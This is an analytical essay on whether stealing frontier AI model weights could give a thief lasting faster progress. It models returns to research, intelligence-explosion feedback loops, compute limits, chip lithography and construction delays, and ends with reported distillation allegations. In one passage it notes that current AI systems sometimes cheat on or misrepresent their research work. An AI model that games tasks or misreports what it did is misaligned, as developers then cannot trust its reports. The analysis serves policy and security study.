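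The gains from scale-dependent algorithms depend on the absolute size of a training run, not on its size relative to the victim's. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. A thief that ran 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, more than 20,000 times the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. The thief could get large gains from every method they studied. It would mainly miss out on methods that start to help only in runs larger than this.

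The thief might also rediscover such methods on its own once it had enough chips. Forethought points out that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because at current scales it might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one. Secrecy therefore protects scale-dependent methods less as the thief's compute grows, and a thief short of compute can't make full use of them anyway.

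Weights don't have this limitation. They are the result of a training run that the thief could not have carried out, so the more progress depends on scale, the more valuable they are compared with the methods behind them. For the same reason, a thief whose chip supply doesn't grow will find the stolen model hard to replace. The thief would need improvements that work at its own scale, and so far the best evidence for these comes from better data and from small models that have yet to match the frontier.

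## Can better algorithms alone turn a theft into lasting faster growth?

A thief that can't get more chips may still be able to get more researchers. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of the stolen model, and those copies can look for the next gain. People who hold this view can accept that a fixed research staff runs into diminishing returns, because they expect an automated staff to keep growing. If they are right, premise 1 fails.

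### A workforce that grows with its own discoveries

If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labor, *L*, grows with efficiency:

L = C · A

*C* stands for compute here, not for the capability index in the formulas on scale dependence. Ord substitutes this product for the research input, *E*, in the growth equation:

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

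g_A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

When *E* was fixed, a higher *A* could only slow growth. Now each improvement in *A* also adds researchers, which raises the growth rate, while still using up an easy discovery, which lowers it. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with *A* even without more chips. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, so progress speeds itself up when *r* is above 1.

The equation works best if *A* measures how efficiently a model runs, but so far *A* has measured how efficiently a developer can train one. Chan and colleagues show that both meanings can lead to the same result. More efficient running allows more copies, and more efficient training produces a more capable model from the same chips. If the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, *L* is again proportional to *A*. Chan and colleagues call this assumed proportional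 rise potentially questionable.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with automated researchers who write papers. One researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If those later doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

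Ideas get harder to find whether or not progress accelerates. Progress accelerates if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last, because the workforce doubles each time.

### What the theft is worth when *r* is above 1

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that *r* is 1.5 and the growth rate rises with *A*^0.2. Adding up the time that each small gain takes shows how long an actor needs to reach any very high level of *A*:

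remaining time ≈ 1 / (0.2 · δ · C^0.6 · A₀^0.2)

*A*₀ is the efficiency at the start. A tenfold gain in *A* immediately makes growth 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as fast and divides the remaining time by the same factor. With a tenth of the compute, the remaining time is 10^0.6, or about 4, times as long.

Suppose on the day of the theft the victim has fully automated its research and is doubling *A* every three months. The thief has a tenth of the victim's compute, and without the theft it would have a tenth of the victim's *A*. Neither adds chips. The table shows how many years each would take to reach a given level of *A*, where 1 is the victim's level on the day of the theft.

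| Level of *A* | Victim | Thief with the theft | Thief without the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 years | 5.4 years | 9.6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 years | 6.7 years | 10.9 years |

The theft lets the thief reach every later level 4.2 years sooner, because it follows the same path as before but skips the stretch from 0.1 to 1. Since the path gets steeper, the thief also grows faster at every later date than it would have without the theft. Two years after the theft, its *A* is 19 times what it would have been. After four years it is 67 times, and after six about 2,000 times. In the earlier example of a stolen stock, where compute grew and there was no feedback, a tenfold gain shrank to 11 percent after four years. So if *r* stays above 1, a theft can have a growth effect.

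The victim still gets further ahead because it has the same *A* as the thief and ten times the compute, so its *A* starts out growing four times as fast. After a year, the victim's *A* has risen 57-fold and the thief's only 2.1-fold. To grow as fast as the victim with a tenth of the compute, the thief would need an *A* a thousand times the victim's.

Under this equation, a tenfold gain in *A* speeds up the thief's progress only as much as having 2.15 times as many chips would. If its compute were growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have that many chips in about ten months. Compute no longer limits how fast progress can become, but it still determines the relative speed of two rivals with the same software.

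This example assumes the thief already had automated researchers. If it had only human ones, the theft would do more. Without the theft, the thief's growth on fixed compute would have slowed as ideas got harder to find, because human researchers don't multiply when *A* rises. The stolen model changes the exponent on *A* in the growth rate from −β to λ−β, which turns the slowdown into an acceleration. This is the best argument for a lasting growth effect, although the thief might have automated its research later anyway.

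The example also leaves out compute for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) adds it with a formula in which labor has a weight of α (alpha) and experiments a weight of 1−α, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. Only labor grows with *A*, so progress accelerates only if α·λ is larger than β. If α is 0.5, the example's *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the thief's progress slows down.

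The same paper uses a lower β of 0.25 in its central case, which makes *r* 1.2. A tenfold gain in *A* would speed the thief up by 12 percent, but having a tenth of the compute would still slow it fourfold.

### Running the same race on a tenth of the compute

In the equation, a better algorithm immediately yields a better model. In practice, a developer first has to train a model with the new algorithm, and a thief with a tenth of the compute can do only a tenth as much training each month.

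A modified version of the AI Futures Model accounts for this. It divides a company's research and development compute among experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. When the company reaches a capability milestone, the model cuts all three to a tenth and holds them there. It then compares the time to the next milestone with the time needed if compute had only stopped growing. The cut makes progress about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.

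The company keeps its best model after the cut, which makes it a good stand-in for a thief that has just copied one. At first, progress falls tenfold, because each month adds only a tenth as much training. It then partly recovers as better algorithms make each new unit of training more valuable. If research slows by a factor of *s*, the overall slowdown, *N*, settles at about:

N = (s · 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

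With the values used above, *s* is 10^0.6, or about 4, and β is 0.4, so *N* is about 5.2. The slowdown is larger than fourfold because the thief reaches each level of capability with less training, so it needs better algorithms than the victim had at that level, and those are harder to find. *N* would be close to *s* if ideas hardly got harder to find, and would approach 10 if they got harder to find extremely quickly.

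The sixfold estimate probably favors the thief. It treats all training as one continuous run, so the thief never has to start a new model from scratch. Some improvements, such as a new network design, may require starting over, which would take a long time with a tenth of the compute.

The estimate also depends heavily on how fast software is improving today and how much that progress relies on experiments. The figure for reliance on experiments comes from a poll of AI researchers. When the cut comes two years before AI can take over an AI company's programming, the median slowdown is closer to five, perhaps because people still do more of the research at that point.

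### Is *r* above 1?

Roughly, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast efficiency has risen with how fast research effort has grown. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Other estimates include lower values.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
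|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | AI software in general, on fixed compute | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. The spread is even wider outside modern AI, where Forethought cites central estimates from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

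If *r* is as high as Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggest, progress could become very fast. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from the three areas, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume *A* first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

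But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. It would also slow a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute by a factor of 25 instead of 4.

Estimates of the ratio *r* may be more reliable than estimates of either exponent, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that historical growth rates can be enough to estimate *r* but not λ and β separately. But a thief needs to know both *r*, which determines whether its progress accelerates, and λ, which determines how much a shortage of chips holds it back.

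Chan and colleagues suspect that growing compute has inflated the estimates of *r*. Compute rose rapidly in the years the data cover, and some of the software gains may have depended on that growth, as gains from scale-dependent algorithms do. If so, *r* would be lower for a thief with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting the authors who published in each field, which could bias *r* in either direction.

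Forethought tries to correct for such problems, but its estimate depends heavily on judgment. It starts with an *r* of 1.4 for computer vision, doubles it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raises it to 4 for improvements after pretraining. It then lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy discoveries that come with ever larger hardware. Finally, it lowers *r* to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse by 2030. Without the doubling, the result would be about 0.6.

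### Efficiency as the weaker side

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides the question into whether AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and whether the computing power needed to run it falls quickly enough. The paper calculates a version of *r* for each, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1.

It compares a roughly 2.5-fold annual gain in the efficiency of running models with a 2.4-fold annual increase in research staff. That gives the 1.07 in the table, barely above the threshold.

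The paper measures capability with METR's time horizons. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Less than half of the growth in time horizons comes from better software, and the paper counts only that part. The result is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

In 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from a plausible range, the values for efficiency and capability were both above 1 in 49 percent of cases. The ranges only reflect how much the published evidence varies, so this figure is not the probability of an acceleration. The finding that efficiency is the weaker side holds up better, since its value was lower than capability's in 80 percent of the simulations. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an acceleration, compared with 85 percent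 of those in the fastest fifth.

Stolen weights can immediately give a thief the ability to do nearly every research task, but the workforce keeps growing only if efficiency keeps improving. The simulations leave out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so they probably overstate what a thief with few chips could achieve.

### How close today's models are

These estimates mostly apply once AI does all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or human labor.

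This estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It assumes a return to research of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency should raise the index by about 7 points, the same as tripling training compute. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own if each additional point made research at least 15 percent more productive.

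Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. If that increase came entirely from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. Labor is also only one input to research, so the gain for research as a whole should be smaller.

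But the threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, the return to research roughly doubles, each point would need to add only about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough.

Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

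METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic is at most evidence of a burst of faster progress. Anthropic's compute was still growing and its human researchers were still working, so the assessment doesn't show what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips. Evidence of a lasting acceleration would be progress that kept speeding up without any increase in compute or human labor.

A thief that stole one of today's models would also need help from human experts. Chan and colleagues note that current systems can't complete some research tasks and sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

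Such a model could speed up the thief's research for a while by writing code and running experiments, but it would probably not start a lasting acceleration. That may change soon. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

### How long an acceleration could last

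Software can improve rapidly for a while even when *r* is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, roughly as much as AI has recently gained each year from software and hardware combined. A thief could therefore make rapid progress for a year without a growth effect.

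An *r* above 1 wouldn't last forever either, because software can't improve without limit. Forethought guesses that the first AI able to automate all AI research will be between a million and 10 million billion times less efficient than the best possible software. In its model, *r* falls steadily as software approaches that limit. If *r* starts at the central estimate of 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress begins to slow.

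Forethought still sees about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A large part of this speedup comes from the sudden increase in labor when AI takes over the research, which Forethought expects to make software progress about eight times as fast. The feedback loop then determines how long the higher speed lasts.

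Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could end early. They expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, which could cause what they call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. Progress would be fast at first and then stop until somebody improved the other process.

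Ord argues that the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, also limits an acceleration. In the equation, every small gain immediately helps to produce the next one, but a developer has to design, train and test a better system before it can contribute. Some rounds take seconds, such as when an agent rewrites its instructions, but those improve only a small part of the system. Improving the pretraining process takes months.

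Growth can become infinitely fast only if these rounds become infinitely short, which Ord considers very unlikely. Once the rounds reach a minimum length, progress may settle into steady exponential growth, much faster than before but no longer accelerating. He adds that researchers can't tell from a limited stretch of data whether progress will keep accelerating, which is another reason to treat estimates of *r* with caution.

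Ord's account includes a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would instead double every three months after the first three and a half years.

A theft that lets the thief skip the first doubling puts the thief two years ahead. At the final pace, two years is eight doublings, so the initial twofold gain grows to 256-fold. The gain then stops growing, because the thief would eventually have reached the same pace without the theft. The theft therefore has a very large level effect, although it would have looked like a growth effect for several years.

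The minimum length of a round probably depends on compute. A training run of a given size takes ten times as long on a tenth of the chips, so a thief with fewer chips would have to accept a longer run or do a smaller one. If the victim's shortest round took three months and the thief's took six, the thief would double its speed half as often. Only more chips or faster training methods could shorten the thief's rounds.

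## Could the stolen model speed up chip supply and data-center construction?

Premise 2 fails if the stolen model makes the thief's compute grow faster year after year.

The model could get more work out of existing chips, design better ones, raise the output of chip factories, or bring in money to buy more chips and data centers. These gains would take anywhere from days, for a software change, to years, for a new factory. Some can happen only once, while others could be repeated.

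### More work from existing chips

Engineers can reduce the time chips spend waiting for data by rewriting kernels, the small programs that run basic operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, on a particular chip. A new kernel needs no new hardware and can quickly be tested for speed, so an automated engineer could probably help here first.

Google has already used AI to get more out of its existing computers. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests pick out the best, had made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. This cut the models' training time by 1 percent, which suggests that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of it. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

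A thief using Huawei's chips would have more to gain, because their software is less mature. If the chips run at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, perfect software could make them at most 3.3 times as productive. Reaching 60 percent would double their output, but the thief could not double it this way again. At the recent pace, world compute takes about nine months to double. The thief could gain more by finding methods that need fewer calculations, but that is algorithmic progress, which the formulas already count in *A*.

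### Better chips from the same factories

AI also helps design chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip places a chip's main blocks in hours rather than the weeks or months that human designers need. The company reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of its Trillium AI chip, with wires 6.2 percent shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts. Shorter wires save space and power, but this is a modest gain in one stage of the design process. Outside researchers have also disputed AlphaChip's original comparisons with other methods.

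A better chip design doesn't improve chips that are already installed. Suppose a thief has 100 units of compute and its suppliers add 50 a year. If a new design doubles the performance of every new chip, the thief has 200 units after a year instead of 150, or a third more. If production keeps growing, new chips eventually make up most of the stock and the gain approaches a doubling. A single better design therefore gives a one-time gain in compute, and only a continuing stream of better designs could raise the growth rate.

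Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how such a stream could arise. In its chip technology loop, AI improves chips and the machines that make them, and the better chips run more AI for further research. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories, whose chips run more AI, which helps design better robots. A third loop uses only software. Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to keep accelerating by itself once AI does all the work in it, and how far each could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

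| Feedback loop | Main delays | Chance of accelerating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to change factories, many months to make chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

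The chance rises to about 75 percent if the software and chip technology loops work together, and to about 90 percent with all three. Forethought calls these numbers very rough. They leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, which may be the main ones for a thief under export controls.

The feedback loops most likely to succeed are also the slowest to start. Forethought expects AI companies to automate their own research first, since they have the data and can test results on a computer. Chip making happens at other companies, where much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to junior ones and experiments involve real materials. A model that can do all the work of an AI researcher may therefore be much less useful to a chip engineer. A thief could partly make up for this by training the model on data from domestic chip makers, but those companies have less experience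 than the leading foreign ones.

### How much automation is enough?

AI may not have to take over all hardware research to raise the growth rate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy in which progress in one area of research makes other areas more productive. In that economy, better technology speeds up further research, and higher economic output funds more of it. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

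A simplified version with only software and hardware research shows how this works. Let *S* be the efficiency of software and *H* the number of calculations a dollar buys. With a constant budget, the effective compute available for research is proportional to *S* · *H*. AI does a share *f*_S of the tasks in software research and a share *f*_H of those in hardware research, and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, a 1 percent increase in effective compute raises research input by *f*_S percent in software and *f*_H percent in hardware.

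The returns to research, *r*, convert research input into progress. If *r*_S and *r*_H are the returns in the two fields, 1 percent more effective compute eventually raises software efficiency by *f*_S·*r*_S percent and hardware efficiency by *f*_H·*r*_H percent. Growth becomes explosive when the two effects add up to more than the initial 1 percent:

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

Each round of improvement causes a larger one if the sum is above 1. If the sum is below 1, the rounds get smaller and the feedback alone cannot sustain growth.

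The threshold can be low because hardware research has been so productive. Forethought reports that each doubling of research inputs has historically produced about five doublings in the calculations a dollar buys, so *r*_H is about 5. If AI does 20 percent of hardware research and no software research, the sum is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assumed a return of about 1 for software. If AI does the same share of both kinds of research, the sum is that share times 6, so the threshold is one sixth, or about 17 percent. If AI did only software research, it would have to do all of it to just reach the threshold.

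These percentages depend heavily on the return to hardware research. The historical figure of 5 includes laboratories and test equipment as well as researchers' work. Forethought expects a lower return when only researchers' work increases, and the return should also fall as chips approach physical limits. The table keeps the return to software research at 1.

| Return to hardware research | Share needed in hardware alone | Share needed in both fields |
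|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The feedback from money lowers the threshold further. If the budget for compute rises by *e* percent whenever *S* · *H* rises by 1 percent, the left side of the condition is multiplied by 1 + *e*. With an *e* of 0.5, the threshold for hardware research alone falls from 20 to 13 percent.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinitely fast within six years when software research is fully automated and other areas are only 5 percent automated. This is consistent with the two-sector formula, which gives 1 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25, above the threshold.

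A theft could raise the long-run growth rate even below the threshold. Suppose human effort in hardware research grows by 4 percent a year and the return is 5, so that hardware improves by 20 percent a year without automation. If AI does 10 percent of the research, each hardware improvement contributes to further research, and the long-run rate rises to 36 percent. A stolen model that permanently raised the automated share would therefore permanently raise the growth rate, as long as the thief had an industry that could turn the research into chips.

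The assumption that AI can easily make up for tasks left to humans matters because those tasks otherwise become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But the thief would have to improve the stolen model itself to keep raising the share of tasks that AI automates.

### Applying the condition to one country

The return of 5 describes an industry spread across many countries. Nvidia designs chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies TSMC with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. An improvement anywhere in this chain benefits everyone who can buy the resulting chips. A country cut off from part of the chain has to reproduce that part before it gets the same benefit from its research.

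The formula also adds up gains from different fields, but the slowest part of a supply chain can hold back the rest. If the thief's model designs excellent chips but domestic factories cannot print them, the design work adds no compute. Even a Chinese lithography machine that worked perfectly would need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese producers' share is below 1 percent even for the photoresists that older types of machine use, and China has barely begun research on the most advanced kind.

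On the other hand, catching up can be easier than inventing. ASML tried liquid xenon as a source of extreme ultraviolet light before switching to droplets of tin, and Chinese engineers can skip xenon. The returns to research could therefore be higher for a while in a country that is behind than in the leading ones. A state able to steal a model's weights could also steal chip-making secrets, and Chinese hackers have already broken into ASML several times.

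The victim's suppliers could use the original model too, in factories that already make the world's best chips, so the stolen copy might speed up the thief's hardware progress without narrowing the gap. But Forethought thinks the balance would change if robots could build factories. It expects China and the Gulf states to play a much larger part then than in earlier stages, because they can expand their industries quickly and have looser regulation.

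### Lithography machines

Making more chips requires either higher yields from existing factories (fabs) or more fabs. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. AI could help find the causes of defects, but yield cannot exceed 100 percent. A fab that raised its yield from 40 to 80 percent would double its output of working chips but could not double it again this way. Further growth would require more machines or more advanced ones, and lithography machines are the hardest for China to get.

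The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML sells them. Export controls have kept them out of China since 2019. Older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a thin layer of water, can make chips in the industry's 7-nanometer class by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometer chips.

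China has just started making its own immersion machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

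An increase from five machines to 20 would be faster than the growth in the world's AI compute so far, but it would start from a tiny base. The 25 machines planned for the two years would equal only 14 percent of the DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. Chinese chip makers will use the first ones for tests rather than volume production. Tom's Hardware also reports that many critical parts still come from Japan, and that supply delays have held this year's output to about five. Potkin quotes JP Morgan analysts who warn that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of production runs.

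China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. In early 2025, engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype that generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the program. The government wants chips from the machine by 2028, but people involved consider 2030 more realistic.

China still has much work to do on the light source for EUV machines. In October 2026, the Shanghai company Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source that it described as 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, but ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China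 can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them suspects that prototype announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, uses ASML's history to estimate how much longer China needs. It compares China's 2025 prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial production of 5-nanometer chips with ASML's EUV machines in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those demonstrations. At the same pace, China would reach that point between 2037 and 2039.

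A second method is to count from the start of each industry's effort. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, 23 years before TSMC's first 5-nanometer production. The same interval would put China at that stage in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in 2021. The two methods give dates between 2032 and 2038 for large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips with domestic immersion machines.

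The Swiss bank UBS seems more optimistic about the older technology. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS thinks China could produce immersion machines in volume within two to five years, but is unlikely to produce EUV machines within a decade. The forecasts are partly about different things, since UBS is predicting when China could make the machines, while the AI Futures Project's forecast requires chip makers to use them in large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometer chips.

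ASML's history is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers only one company, and that company did not have an AI model that could automate research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, replace some physical experiments with simulations, and get more information from the rest. Automated laboratories could also run more experiments. But toolmakers have to test their machines on real wafers with chip makers, and ASML took more than a decade to get from its first demonstration machines to commercial production.

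Physical testing could limit the gain, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a thief that steals a model at the start of 2027 would otherwise need ten years to produce EUV chips commercially, with half that time spent on thinking and programming and half on physical experiments. If the model makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half years. Even if that work were instant, the project would take five years. To reach EUV production before 2030, the thief would have to speed up the experiments as well.

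Domestic lithography could eventually have a growth effect, because it would let the thief keep adding fabs without foreign permission. But this would take so long that the thief would probably have trained several successors to the stolen model by then.

### Construction times

Chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the more extra compute a company wants, the longer it has to wait after deciding to invest, because larger amounts require new data centers, power plants and eventually fabs.

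| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

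These figures come from companies with normal access to suppliers. For example, a fab upgrade takes about two years mainly because ASML and other toolmakers need 12 to 18 months to deliver machines. A thief that cannot order from ASML would have to wait much longer.

Construction can go much faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. AI could help by improving designs, planning deliveries and, with better robots, doing some of the building. It would have less influence over permits and local opposition. American environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, although a government determined to build a data center could skip such steps.

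Faster construction can give a thief a large one-time gain in capacity without raising its long-run growth rate. Suppose the thief starts building 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before, and every project takes two years. If the stolen model cuts this to one year, capacity arrives a year earlier, so at any later date the thief has 2.5 times as much as it would have had. After that gain, its capacity grows at the same rate as before.

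Finishing projects faster does raise the annual growth rate if each project has to succeed before the next can start. Investors who triple their capacity with each project increase it 1.7-fold a year if construction and evaluation take two years, and threefold if they take one. Epoch AI expects private investors to proceed this way because they want to see returns before spending more. A government that treats AI as a national security matter might not wait for returns, and would then gain less from faster projects.

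Epoch AI also expects growth in compute to slow as projects get larger. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, which would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet, and is growing faster than the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI took as the existing trend. If delays would otherwise lengthen, a stolen model that only prevented this would still make the thief's compute grow faster than it would have without the model.

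### Money for more chips

The stolen model could also earn money, which would pay for more compute and then better models. Epoch AI argues that efficient models like DeepSeek's are more likely to increase spending on chips than to reduce it, although some people expected a reduction because developers could do more with fewer chips. Better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding, and cheaper AI can replace more human labor. During the recent period of rapid algorithmic progress, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold.

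The pattern may not continue. American spending on computing equipment grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of national income in 2000, but that share then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. One explanation is that people already had most of the computers they wanted. Epoch AI thinks AI could avoid a similar decline if it can do most human jobs. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy and computing hardware about 0.6 percent, so replacing workers with AI could raise spending on compute up to 100-fold.

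Even that would be a one-time increase in compute's share of the economy. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase 100-fold in about five years, and after that it could grow only as fast as the economy. AI might make the economy grow faster, and the model by Davidson and colleagues includes this economic feedback.

A thief would also find it harder than the victim to make money from the model, because the stolen copy would compete with the victim's version and foreign customers might avoid it. A state could instead use the model in its own economy or pay for the chips with taxes. China is already spending heavily through its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund. The fund's third phase has about $48 billion, and its targets include lithography.

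However, export controls limit China more than money does, because they prevent it from buying the most advanced machines. An immersion machine from ASML costs nearly $90 million, so a typical year's output of 130 would cost less than $12 billion, a quarter of that fund. China's spending on the equipment it can get is growing slowly by the standards of AI. TrendForce cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending on fab equipment will rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028, or about 17 percent a year. Those figures include equipment for memory and older kinds of chips, so production of AI chips could grow faster.

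The value of the extra money therefore depends on what the thief can buy. If it could buy foreign chips and had data centers ready, it could turn revenue into compute within about half a year. If it couldn't buy foreign chips, it would have to spend much of the money on domestic factories and lithography machines, and it might wait a decade for the most advanced chips.

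## How long does the gain from copying last, and can it be repeated?

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which stolen weights sped up the thief's own AI research. The nearest evidence comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American companies and officials say Chinese developers have repeatedly distilled competitors' models without permission.

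### The allegations and the replies

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, compiled Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic says the companies made at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It links more than 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These counts are Anthropic's own and cover different periods. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

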